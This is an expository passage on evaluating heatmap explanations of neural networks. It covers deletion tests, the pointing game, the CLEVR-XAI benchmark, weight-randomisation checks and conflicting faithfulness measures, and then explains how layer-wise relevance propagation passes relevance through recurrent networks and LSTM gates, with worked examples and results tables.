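A heatmap that outlines the object can be a wrong explanation even when the model uses the object. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, use the example of a handwritten "3". Highlighting the whole digit does not show why the classifier preferred "3" to "8" or "9". A useful heatmap would mark the middle bar and the empty space on the left, where the other digits have a stroke.

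Researchers also measured the clarity of heatmaps by file size, because noisy images compress poorly. On three collections of photographs, LRP heatmaps averaged 13 to 14 kilobytes as JPEG files, compared with 22 to 25 kilobytes for sensitivity analysis. File size doesn't measure faithfulness, since a blank image would produce an even smaller file.

### The deletion test

If a heatmap has found the pixels that a model relies on, destroying them should quickly lower the class score. Bach and colleagues first tested this by flipping the pixels of black-and-white images. Samek, Binder and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs:

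1. Divide the image into small squares and rank them by relevance.
2. Record the class score of the intact image.
3. Replace the most relevant square with random colours and record the new score.
4. Do the same with the next square, leaving the earlier ones replaced, until L squares are gone.
5. Average the drop in the score over all steps, and then over many images.

If x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and f is the class score, the result for one image is

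average drop = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

where k runs from 0 to L. Papers usually call this the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). A larger value is better. In the following example, three squares are replaced, first in order of relevance and then in random order:

| Squares replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, most relevant first | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | |
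| Drop | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Score, random order | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | |
| Drop | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The drops in the first order add up to 1.65. The average includes the zero at the start, so the sum is divided by four, which gives 0.41. The random order shows how much the score falls when the damage has nothing to do with relevance. The test uses only the order of the squares, so doubling every relevance value would not change the result.

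Samek, Binder and colleagues replaced 100 squares of 9 by 9 pixels, about 16% of each image, and repeated this ten times with new random colours. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections. LRP produced the largest average drop on all three, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of the alpha-beta rule. Sensitivity analysis did worse than a random order on SUN397, a collection of scenes. Several of these researchers had developed LRP, but they used the settings from the original LRP paper rather than tuning them for the test.

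A heatmap can do well on this test even if it ranks only the first few squares correctly. Deleting the least relevant squares first checks the other end of the ranking, since the score should then stay high for as long as possible. *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues, 2024) describes a measure that averages the gap between the two curves. If the scores in the example were 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 with the least relevant squares deleted first, the gaps would be 0, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.65, and their average would be 0.375. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, reports that some methods do well in one deletion order and poorly in the other.

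### Images unlike the training data

A photograph with patches of random colour is unlike anything in the training data. The network's score may fall because it has lost important evidence, or because it responds unpredictably to unfamiliar images. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, by Arras, Osman and Samek, raises this objection to deletion tests in general.

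Some researchers respond by choosing a less conspicuous replacement. *Playing the network backward* (2026) fills deleted pixels with the mean value of each colour channel. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues use patches from a blurred copy of the image, which removes texture but keeps the colours roughly the same. They acknowledge that the result depends on the replacement, and no choice is neutral. A blurred patch of sky, for example, is still recognisably sky. Samek, Binder and colleagues preferred random colours because they wanted to call a region relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score.

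Another reply is the "remove and retrain" test, which deletes the most relevant pixels from every training image, trains a new network on the damaged images and measures how much accuracy falls. Damaged images are then familiar to the network. Arras, Osman and Samek object that this tests a different network from the one the heatmaps explain. The new network can also learn to use evidence that the old one did not use. If it learned to recognise horses by their shape after the copyright tags were gone, its accuracy would stay high, and a heatmap that had correctly marked the tags would score badly.

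In the retraining test, neither integrated gradients nor guided backpropagation did better than a random ranking of pixels, though both do much better on other tests. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline image to the real image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU.

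### The pointing game and relevance inside the object

Localisation tests leave the image and the network unchanged and compare the heatmap with a labelled object. The pointing game counts a hit if the most relevant pixel lies inside the object, and the score is the share of images with a hit. Other measures use the whole heatmap. Suppose an image has six pixels, two of which belong to the object. The object pixels have relevance 5 and 1, and the background pixels have relevance 2, 1, 1 and 0.

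| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | The highest value, 5, is inside | Hit |
| Relevance mass accuracy | (5 + 1) / 10 | 0.6 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | One of the top two pixels is inside | 0.5 |

Relevance mass accuracy is the share of all relevance that lies inside the object. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the k most relevant pixels that lie inside the object, where k is the number of pixels in the object, here two. Unlike mass accuracy, rank accuracy depends only on the order of the relevance values, not on their size.

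All of these scores need a suitable baseline. ImageNet photographs usually show one large object near the middle, so always pointing at the centre scores well without using the network or even the image. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of 13 explanation methods on eight networks, drew the smallest possible box around each ImageNet object. A randomly chosen pixel fell inside the box 61% of the time, so a pointing-game score of 0.65 would be barely better than chance. The study relies mainly on the share of relevance inside the object's exact outline instead. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) argues that researchers should compare heatmaps with the best trivial map, such as one that always favours the centre, because a random map is too easy to beat.

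Ties can also distort the pointing game. If any pixel tied for the highest value counted as a hit when it fell inside the object, a uniform heatmap would get a perfect score, as *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) points out. Its pointing game breaks ties at random. Tie-breaking matters for heatmaps made of large blocks or rounded to a few levels.

The more basic problem is that these tests assume the model uses the object. Arras, Osman and Samek cite image classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, or wrongly detect a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. If a classifier identifies sheep by the pasture, a faithful heatmap should mark the pasture and fail the pointing game. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the explanation method is poor or the classifier relies on the background.

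### A benchmark with known answers

Arras, Osman and Samek built CLEVR-XAI to remove this ambiguity. It has 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with three to ten geometric objects of various colours, sizes, shapes and materials on a plain grey surface. The network has to answer questions about the scene, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The question determines which object matters, and the background contains no useful information. The objects are at random positions, so a heatmap does not benefit from always highlighting the centre.

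The 39,761 simple questions each concern one object, whose outline serves as the correct answer for the heatmap. Another 100,000 questions involve counting, comparisons or spatial relations, so more than one object may matter. The network combines convolutional layers for the image with a recurrent network for the question. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and the comparison uses only these correct answers:

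| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP (z+-rule, with the zB-rule at the pixels) | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| z+-rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

When any object in the scene counted as correct, integrated gradients reached a mass accuracy of 0.97 and LRP 0.96. Both methods therefore placed very little relevance on the background, but integrated gradients placed about a quarter of its relevance on the wrong objects, compared with about a tenth for LRP. On the complex questions, with the strictest choice of relevant objects, LRP reached a mass accuracy of 0.82 and integrated gradients 0.67.

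The network could answer some questions without using the object itself, since a shadow, for example, might reveal the object's shape. Arras, Osman and Samek therefore repeated the comparison using only questions about colour, which the network has to answer from the object itself. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87, and the other scores changed little.

The scores depend heavily on tuning. For each method, Arras, Osman and Samek tried several variants and reported the one that did best on the benchmark, which an ordinary user could not do. With a black baseline image, a common choice, integrated gradients would have scored 0.27 on both measures. LRP with the epsilon rule in every layer also did very poorly. The heatmap's three colour channels had to be combined into one value per pixel, and summing the squares of the channel values usually gave the best mass accuracy. Squaring gives large values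 more weight. In the six-pixel example, it would raise mass accuracy from 0.6 to 26/32, or 0.81, without changing the order of the pixels.

Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 for objects of more than 1,000 pixels, so its coarse heatmaps probably explain much of its low score. The benchmark is good evidence that LRP can find the object a question refers to, at least in this 12-layer network. It is weaker evidence about deep networks that classify photographs, where the choice of LRP rule may have different effects.

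### Randomising the weights

A heatmap that explains a network should change if the network changes. Adebayo and colleagues test this by replacing the learned weights with random ones, starting with the top layer and working down, and comparing the new heatmap with the original after each step. If the two stay similar, the heatmap can't depend much on what the network has learned. They also train a new network on shuffled labels and compare its heatmaps with those of the original network.

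The gradient and Grad-CAM passed these tests, while guided backpropagation failed. Gradient times input and integrated gradients had mixed results. Their absolute values still showed the shape of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, because both methods multiply by the input. But the signs changed so much that the rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps fell to about zero almost immediately.

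Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, applied the test to methods that, like most forms of LRP, use modified rules in place of the gradient. They confirmed that a bug in the earlier study's code had kept guided backpropagation's heatmaps identical when the early layers changed. Guided backpropagation still failed in their own runs, as did the z+-rule and deep Taylor decomposition. Of the modified methods, only DeepLIFT passed. It compares activations with those for a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. LRP-0 avoids this problem because it is equivalent to gradient times input.

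Sixt and colleagues explain that the z+-rule mixes relevance in non-negative proportions at every layer, so after many layers the pattern hardly depends on the relevance at the top layer. They also kept the trained weights and explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. The methods that had failed produced almost the same heatmap for both classes.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, question the randomisation test, arguing that its result depends on the task. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, even a random network may respond mainly to the digit, and its heatmap will resemble the correct one. To avoid this, they placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the photograph from a chosen group of classes. The heatmaps marked both photographs with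 a random network, but the gradient and guided backpropagation both marked only the espresso with the trained one. Guided backpropagation can thus depend on the learned weights, although the evidence is mostly example heatmaps.

Binder, Weber and colleagues object to the way the test measures similarity. A common measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

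where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two heatmaps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. For two maps of unrelated random noise, the covariance is about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that produced nothing but noise would therefore pass with an excellent score. This favours the gradient, whose heatmaps are noisy in deep networks.

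They also show that a faithful heatmap should not change completely after randomisation. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no choice of weights above them can make the grass relevant. In a ResNet, skip connections carry much of the signal past the randomised layers, so the class scores before and after randomisation remain correlated. Regions with large activations also tend to stay important. For two equally large groups of inputs whose activations differ by at least a factor of ten, their formula gives the weaker group at most about a 3% chance of contributing more after randomisation.

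To compare the randomisation test with deletion, Binder, Weber and colleagues replaced the most relevant regions of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred patches. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did much better than the gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of what the randomisation test would suggest. They conclude that researchers should use randomisation only as a pass-or-fail check and not to rank the methods that pass. This is a reasonable limit on the test, but some rules also give nearly the same heatmap for different classes, and the objections to random weights do not apply to that finding because it comes from the trained network.

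CLEVR-XAI also leaves open whether the z+-rule ignores the network's upper layers. Arras, Osman and Samek saw no sign that it does, since its heatmaps depended on the question. However, the question changes the activations during the forward pass, and the z+-rule uses these activations to divide relevance. The rule can therefore find the right object even if the choice of output class has little influence on the heatmap.

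### Do the tests agree with one another?

Tests meant to measure the same property often give conflicting results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a study by Tomsett and co-workers, who found only weak correlations between popular measures of faithfulness. The method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another. *DocXEval* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared rankings of explanation methods for models that process documents. One faithfulness measure had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with others, but two measures were not correlated with any of the rest.

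*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduces a measure that builds a new predictor from the explanations and tests it on unseen data. Across 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, the measure's rankings of four explanation methods had an average correlation of 0.45 with the rankings from one established faithfulness measure and 0.43 with those from another. The measures partly agree, but choosing a different one could easily change which method ranks first.

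Some of this disagreement is noise, but some would remain even with perfect measurements. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine three common measures and prove that any two of them can rank some pair of explanations in opposite order. One of the three, sufficiency, measures how much the score drops if only the marked region remains, so a small drop is good. Another, comprehensiveness, measures how much the score drops if the marked region is removed, so a large drop is good.

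For example, suppose that a car detector adds 0.6 to the score if it finds at least one wheel and 0.3 if it finds a number plate. A picture with two wheels and a plate scores 0.9. One explanation marks a single wheel, and another marks the plate:

| Marked region | Score with only this region | Score without this region |
|---|---|---|
| One wheel | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Number plate | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The wheel does better on sufficiency, with a drop of 0.3 against 0.6, but the plate does better on comprehensiveness, with a drop of 0.3 against zero, because the second wheel can replace the first. Both calculations are correct. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithfulness" leaves several choices open, and that the right test depends on what the explanation claims and how people will use it. Someone who wants enough evidence to support the prediction would prefer the wheel, while someone who wants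 to know which single part the score depends on would prefer the plate.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tunes its method separately for each test, selecting one configuration for its localisation results and another for its deletion results. The high scores on the two tests may therefore belong to different heatmaps. A user who wants a single heatmap that does well on both tests needs to see both scores for the same settings.

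## How is relevance passed back through a recurrent network?

A recurrent network contains a loop, because each new state depends on the current input and on the previous state:

hₜ = φ(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the input at step t and hₜ is the state after that step. W and U are tables of weights, b is a list of biases and φ is an activation function. For text, xₜ is a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word.

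### Unrolling the network in time

LRP works backwards from layer to layer, so it needs a network without loops. Since every sequence has an end, we can unroll the recurrent loop into one copy of the layer for each step. A 20-word sentence gives 20 layers with the same weights, and each layer takes in a new word. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) notes that LRP applies to any network whose connections never lead back to an earlier neuron, which includes an unrolled recurrent network.

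Suppose that the state is a single number, that each step halves the old state and adds the input, and that the inputs are 4, 2 and 3. The forward pass fills the left half of this table from top to bottom, and LRP-0 fills the right half from bottom to top:

| Step | Input | Half of old state | New state | Relevance of state | Relevance of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
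| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

At step 3, the input contributed 3 of the final 5 and the state after step 2 contributed the other 2. That state therefore has a relevance of 2, which is split equally between the first two inputs because they contributed equally to it. The first input is the largest, but the network halves it twice by the end, so its relevance is only 1. The relevances of the three inputs add up to 5, as conservation requires.

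Conservation of relevance matters more in a recurrent network than in an image classifier. In an image classifier, every pixel is usually the same number of layers from the output, so a rule that inflated relevance by a fixed factor in each layer would only change the scale of the heatmap. In an unrolled recurrent network, the first word is many layers further from the output than the last, so the same rule would exaggerate the relevance of early words.

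Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, demonstrate the problem with sequences of 100 symbols. Every symbol is the same except the one at step 80, which is one of two others and determines the class. Their recurrent network classified every sequence correctly, so step 80 should receive nearly all the relevance. They used the alpha-beta rule with α = 1.5 and β = 0, which breaks the condition α − β = 1. By the rule's formula, a neuron then passes back 1.5 times its relevance, so ten steps multiply the total by about 58. Without normalisation, the relevance exploded in the early steps. When they rescaled the shares at each layer to add up to one, step 80 clearly stood out.

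### Gates and memory in an LSTM

Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences because the training signal tends to vanish or explode as it passes back through the steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, reduces this problem with memory cells. The network updates a cell mainly by adding to it, so information from the first word can persist until the last. Gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal, control how much enters, stays in and leaves the cell.

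At each step, a standard LSTM computes six quantities:

| Quantity | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i) | Controls how much new information enters |
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f) | Controls how much old memory stays |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o) | Controls how much of the memory leaves |
| Candidate | c̃ₜ = tanh(W_c xₜ + U_c hₜ₋₁ + b_c) | New information for the memory |
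| Memory cell | cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ | Old memory plus new information |
| State | hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) | Output of this step |

The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the gates between 0 and 1, and tanh keeps the candidate between −1 and 1. A layer usually has many memory cells, each with its own gates, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. A classifier typically computes its class scores from the last state. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a related design that also multiplies signals by gates.

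LRP can handle most of these formulas with the rules for convolutional networks. The gates and the candidate begin with weighted sums, and researchers have mostly used the epsilon rule for these. Relevance passes through σ and tanh unchanged, as it does through ReLU. The memory cell is a sum of two terms, so LRP can divide the cell's relevance between them in proportion to their values. Only the three products of a gate and a signal need a new rule. The signal is the candidate in one product, the old memory in another and tanh(cₜ) in the third.

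### Dividing the relevance of a product

Other LRP rules divide relevance among the terms of a sum, so they don't cover the product of a gate and a signal. Gradient times input would credit each of them with the whole product, as in the earlier example of x·y, and the total would double. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) discount an earlier comparison by Ancona and co-workers, in which LRP did poorly, because the comparison sent relevance through the products by ordinary backpropagation, which breaks conservation.

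Researchers have proposed several rules that do keep the total. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, give everything to the signal and nothing to the gate. This rule later acquired the name LRP-all, for "signal-take-all". Ding and co-workers, who were explaining machine translation, divided relevance in proportion to the two values (LRP-prop). Arjona-Medina and co-workers, who wanted to trace delayed rewards back to the actions that earned them, also considered equal halves (LRP-half). For a gate g, a signal s and a product with relevance R, the rules are:

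| Rule | Relevance of gate | Relevance of signal |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 0 | R |
| LRP-half | R/2 | R/2 |
| LRP-prop | g/(g + s) · R | s/(g + s) · R |

LRP-prop has the same weakness as LRP-0 when the denominator is small. With a gate g of 0.5 and a signal s of −0.4, the gate receives five times the product's relevance and the signal receives minus four times. In one experiment, Arras and colleagues needed a stabilising term of 0.2 in the denominator of this rule, compared with 0.001 elsewhere. They also tried a variant, LRP-abs, that uses the absolute values of g and s so they cannot cancel.

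### One step of the backward pass

Suppose that a memory cell holds 3 when the network reaches the current word. The forget gate is 0.8, the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is 0.8. The new content of the cell is

0.8 · 3 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 2.4 + 0.4 = 2.8

Suppose also that the backward pass has assigned this cell a relevance of 1.4. Ignoring the small ε, the cell divides it in proportion to the two terms. The old memory's term receives 1.4 · 2.4/2.8 = 1.2, and the new term receives 1.4 · 0.4/2.8 = 0.2. Each term is a product, so each rule then divides its relevance between a gate and a signal:

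| Rule | Input gate | Candidate | Forget gate | Old memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| LRP-half | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| LRP-prop | 0.077 | 0.123 | 0.253 | 0.947 |

The candidate's relevance passes through tanh, and the epsilon rule divides it between the current word's embedding and the previous state. The word's relevance is the sum of the shares assigned to the numbers in its embedding. The remaining relevance continues to the previous step through both the previous state and the old memory. If a gate has relevance, the epsilon rule divides it the same way.

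The choice of rule has a large effect over many steps. At each step, LRP-half splits the relevance of the term containing the old memory equally between that memory and the forget gate, even if the gate is fully open. After ten steps in which nothing new enters the cell, less than 0.1% of the relevance would remain in the memory, and the forget gates of the ten intervening words would have received the rest.

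Under LRP-all, relevance fades only as fast as the memory itself. If the network added a term pₜ₋ₙ to the cell n steps ago, Arras and colleagues show that its relevance is

Rₜ₋ₙ = (fₜ · fₜ₋₁ · … · fₜ₋ₙ₊₁) · pₜ₋ₙ · Rₜ/cₜ

where Rₜ is the relevance of the cell at step t. (They assume for simplicity that the candidate depends only on the current word.) In the example, Rₜ/cₜ is 1.4/2.8 = 0.5. If every forget gate were 0.8, a term of 0.4 from ten steps earlier would have shrunk to 11% of its original size and would receive a relevance of about 0.02. This is reasonable, because that term also makes up very little of the present memory.

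### Why the gate might deserve nothing

Arras and colleagues justify LRP-all by arguing that gates control the flow of information and are not information themselves. They add that the gate has already influenced the result by the time relevance reaches the product. If the input gate in the example were 1 instead of 0.5, the new term would be 0.8, and the cell's relevance of 1.4 would split into 1.05 and 0.35. The candidate would then receive 0.35 instead of 0.2.

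*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) reaches the same rule by treating a gate as a weight that changes at every step. LRP assigns relevance to activations but never to weights, so LRP-all assigns none to gates. The analogy is incomplete because an ordinary weight is fixed by training, whereas a gate's value depends on the words the network has read. If a word matters only because it opens or closes a gate, LRP-all assigns it no relevance for that effect.

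Arras and colleagues also derive LRP-all from deep Taylor decomposition. They write the relevance of a product as

R = σ(z_g) · tanh(z_s) · k

where z_g and z_s are the sums that the gate and the signal compute before their activation functions, and k is a constant. A sigmoid is never exactly zero, so R is zero only when z_s is zero. The nearest such point has the same z_g as the input. Since the gate does not change between the two points, its term in the expansion is zero.

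The signal's term is only approximate because tanh is curved. For a candidate of 0.8, z_s is about 1.10, and the expansion overstates the relevance by 37%, whereas LRP-all passes on the actual amount. If the signal used ReLU, the expansion and LRP-all would agree exactly. The derivation also treats k as constant, so Sixt and Landgraf's objections to this assumption in convolutional networks apply here.

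LRP-all is still in use. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) describes a common setting for LSTMs that is the same rule, multiplying the shares of signals by 1 and those of gates by 0. The paper's networks process events that link people or countries, such as contacts during an epidemic, and keep a recurrent memory for each person or country. Earlier explanation methods covered only the stages after this memory and could miss early links in a chain of infections. Passing relevance back through the memory can reveal these links.

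Some recent work leaves out the gates. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), which predicts how long equipment will keep working, treats the full backward pass through its LSTM as out of scope and instead divides relevance among the inputs in proportion to the absolute values of their weights. The paper calls this LRP-0, but the formula contains neither activations nor gates. An input of zero can therefore receive relevance, and each hidden unit divides its relevance in the same proportions for every sequence. The method thus loses the distinction between sensitivity and contribution that motivated LRP.

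### Deleting words from film reviews

The first test of LRP-all used sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The classifier assigned each sentence to one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. It combined two LSTMs, one processing the sentence forwards and the other backwards. Its accuracy was 46.3% on the five classes and 82.9% when classifying sentences only as positive or negative.

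Arras and colleagues took the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and deleted up to five words from each by setting their embeddings to zero. If the classifier had been right about a sentence, they deleted the words most relevant to the correct class first, as in the deletion test for images. If it had been wrong, they deleted the least relevant words first. Those words should be evidence against the correct class, so deleting them should correct some of the mistakes.

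In both cases, deleting words according to LRP had a larger effect than deleting them according to sensitivity analysis or at random. Sensitivity analysis did worse than random deletion on the sentences the classifier had got wrong. It scores words by squared gradients, which are never negative, so its lowest scores mark words that do not matter, such as "of" and "that", instead of words that count against the class.

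LRP and sensitivity analysis also differed in which words they scored as most relevant to "very positive" across the whole test set. LRP's list included "funnier", "charm" and "excellent", while sensitivity analysis listed "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully". A version of LRP that also spread the biases' relevance over the inputs did slightly worse than standard LRP, so conserving relevance exactly did not help here.

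Sensitivity analysis is a weak baseline, and the 2017 experiment did not compare different rules for gates. Arras and colleagues compared such rules in 2019, using the same classifier and more methods, including occlusion and contextual decomposition. Occlusion sets one word's embedding to zero and measures how much the output changes. Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch and co-workers designed for LSTMs, splits every state into a part due to a chosen word and a part due to the rest of the sentence.

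This time they removed up to three words. They scaled the change in accuracy so that random removal scores 0 and occlusion, measured by the change in probability, scores 100:

| Method | Most relevant first, correct sentences | Least relevant first, wrong sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (probability) | 100 | 100 |
| LRP-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion (score before softmax) | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
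| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP-prop | 15 | 11 |
| LRP-abs | −1 | −1 |
| LRP-half | −3 | 3 |

Occlusion has an advantage in this test because it measures almost the same thing. Occlusion and contextual decomposition are also slow because they need another forward pass for every word, while LRP needs one forward and one backward pass for the whole sentence. LRP-all came close to occlusion at finding words that support the correct class, but was only about half as good at finding words that count against it. The other three rules for gates were not much better than removing words at random.

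Heatmaps from LRP-all also show how the classifier combines words. In 213 phrases like "not good" that the classifier judged negative, the relevance for the negative class averaged 2.5 for the negation and −1.4 for the positive word. Negations can receive relevance under LRP-all because they enter the candidate as well as the gates. The heatmap for the misclassified sentence "it never fails to engage us" suggests the classifier relied on "fails" and ignored "never".

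### Arithmetic with known answers

Because deleting words leaves ungrammatical sentences, Arras and colleagues also trained LSTMs on arithmetic problems for which the correct relevance is known. Each item in a sequence is a pair of numbers, one of which is zero. The nonzero number comes second in all but two of the pairs. The network has to add the two nonzero numbers that come first in their pairs, or subtract the later one from the earlier one, and ignore the rest.

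If the two numbers are 0.9 and 0.6, for example, the answer to the subtraction problem is 0.3. A correct explanation assigns a relevance of 0.9 to the first number, −0.6 to the second and zero to the other items. Over many sequences, the correlation between a number's relevance and its value should be 1 for the first number and −1 for the second.

Each LSTM had only one memory cell. Arras and colleagues trained 50 of them for each problem on sequences of 4 to 10 items, and tested the explanations on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 items. All the networks solved their problem almost perfectly, so a wrong explanation could not be due to a wrong answer. The last two columns show how much of the relevance, ignoring signs, fell on the two numbers that mattered:

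| Method | Correlation with first number (subtraction) | Correlation with second number (subtraction) | Share on both (subtraction) | Share on both (addition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% | 100% |
| Gradient times input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% | 100% |
| Occlusion | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% | 100% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% | 100% |
| LRP-half | 0.08 | −0.29 | 42% | 54% |
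| LRP-abs | 0.01 | −0.23 | 15% | 18% |
| LRP-prop | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15% | 18% |

Subtraction is harder to explain than addition because its result depends on the order of the numbers, so the network has to use its gates to store which came first. Occlusion probably fails because it removes one of the two numbers, and no training sequence had only one. Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition fails because it approximates the gates with straight lines, which is inaccurate when a gate is nearly open or nearly closed.

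LRP-half, LRP-abs and LRP-prop fail even on addition, which is strong evidence against using them in standard LSTMs. The evidence for LRP-all is less complete, because its results on these problems got worse when Arras and colleagues gave the LSTM more memory cells. They suggest that larger networks may also store the numbers in the gates, where LRP-all cannot detect them.

### Hybrid documents and subject-verb agreement

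Poerner and colleagues designed two versions of the pointing game that use the most relevant word instead of the most relevant pixel. Neither test needs deleted words or human labels.

The first test used hybrid documents, made by shuffling the sentences of many documents and joining them in groups of ten. The original documents were posts from 20 newsgroups and positive or negative reviews from Yelp. A classifier assigned a class to each hybrid document. If it chose "electronics", for example, the most relevant word should come from a sentence originally in a post about electronics.

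The second test used Wikipedia sentences cut off just before the verb. The network had to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the most relevant word should be the subject, "link", not the nearer noun, "editor", so the explanation has to follow a dependency across several words.

They tested a GRU, an LSTM and two quasi-recurrent networks, which combine convolution with gates. They also used a convolutional network in the first test. The hit rates for the LSTM were:

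| Method | Hybrid newsgroup posts | Hybrid reviews | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| LIMSSE | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Occlusion of one word | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Random word | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.27 |

Poerner and colleagues introduced LIMSSE, which runs the network on 3,000 random snippets of up to six words and fits a weighted sum to the results. It did best overall on the hybrid documents but poorly on the verbs, because no snippet contains both ends of a long dependency. Its hit rate on the verbs was 0.67, about the same as the 0.66 from always choosing the word just before the verb. Cell decomposition, an older method related to contextual decomposition, tracks what remains in the memory cell. It did well on the LSTM but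 was less reliable on other networks.

LRP and DeepLIFT were the most consistent methods. LRP found the subject in 86% to 91% of cases on all four recurrent networks. The scores on reviews are less informative, since a randomly chosen word is right 70% of the time. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that the correct answers are imperfect, because a positive review can contain a negative sentence, and a word like "few" can indicate a plural verb although it isn't the subject.

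This comparison supports LRP-all over other explanation methods, but it doesn't test other rules for gates, because Poerner and colleagues gave gates no relevance in either LRP or DeepLIFT. Their results also show that LRP is no longer the same as gradient times input once a network has gates. On the convolutional network, the two methods had equal hit rates of 0.89 on newsgroup posts and 0.86 on reviews, as the proof for ReLU networks would suggest. On the LSTM, their hit rates on newsgroup posts differed by 20 percentage points.

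Part of the difference between LRP and gradient times input comes from tanh. For a candidate value of 0.8, the sum before tanh is 1.10 and the slope of tanh at that point is 0.36. Gradient times input multiplies these two numbers and assigns the sum a relevance of only 0.40, whereas LRP assigns it the full 0.8. This loss can recur at every step, so gradients tend to understate the relevance of early words.

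### When a gate carries the information

LRP-all can miss an important event if the network records it only in a gate. Arras and colleagues show this with a simple game in which a player moves left or right to collect a moneybag and coins. Only coins collected after the moneybag count, and the player receives the whole reward at the end. An LSTM reads the record of a game and predicts the reward, and LRP divides this prediction among the player's moves.

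One experiment used a modified LSTM without forget or output gates. Its candidate value depended only on the current event, and its input gate depended only on previous states. The network learned to count coins in memory and to open the input gate of this counter once the player had the moneybag. LRP-all gave relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. LRP-prop and LRP-half gave relevance to the moneybag and to the moves that led to it.

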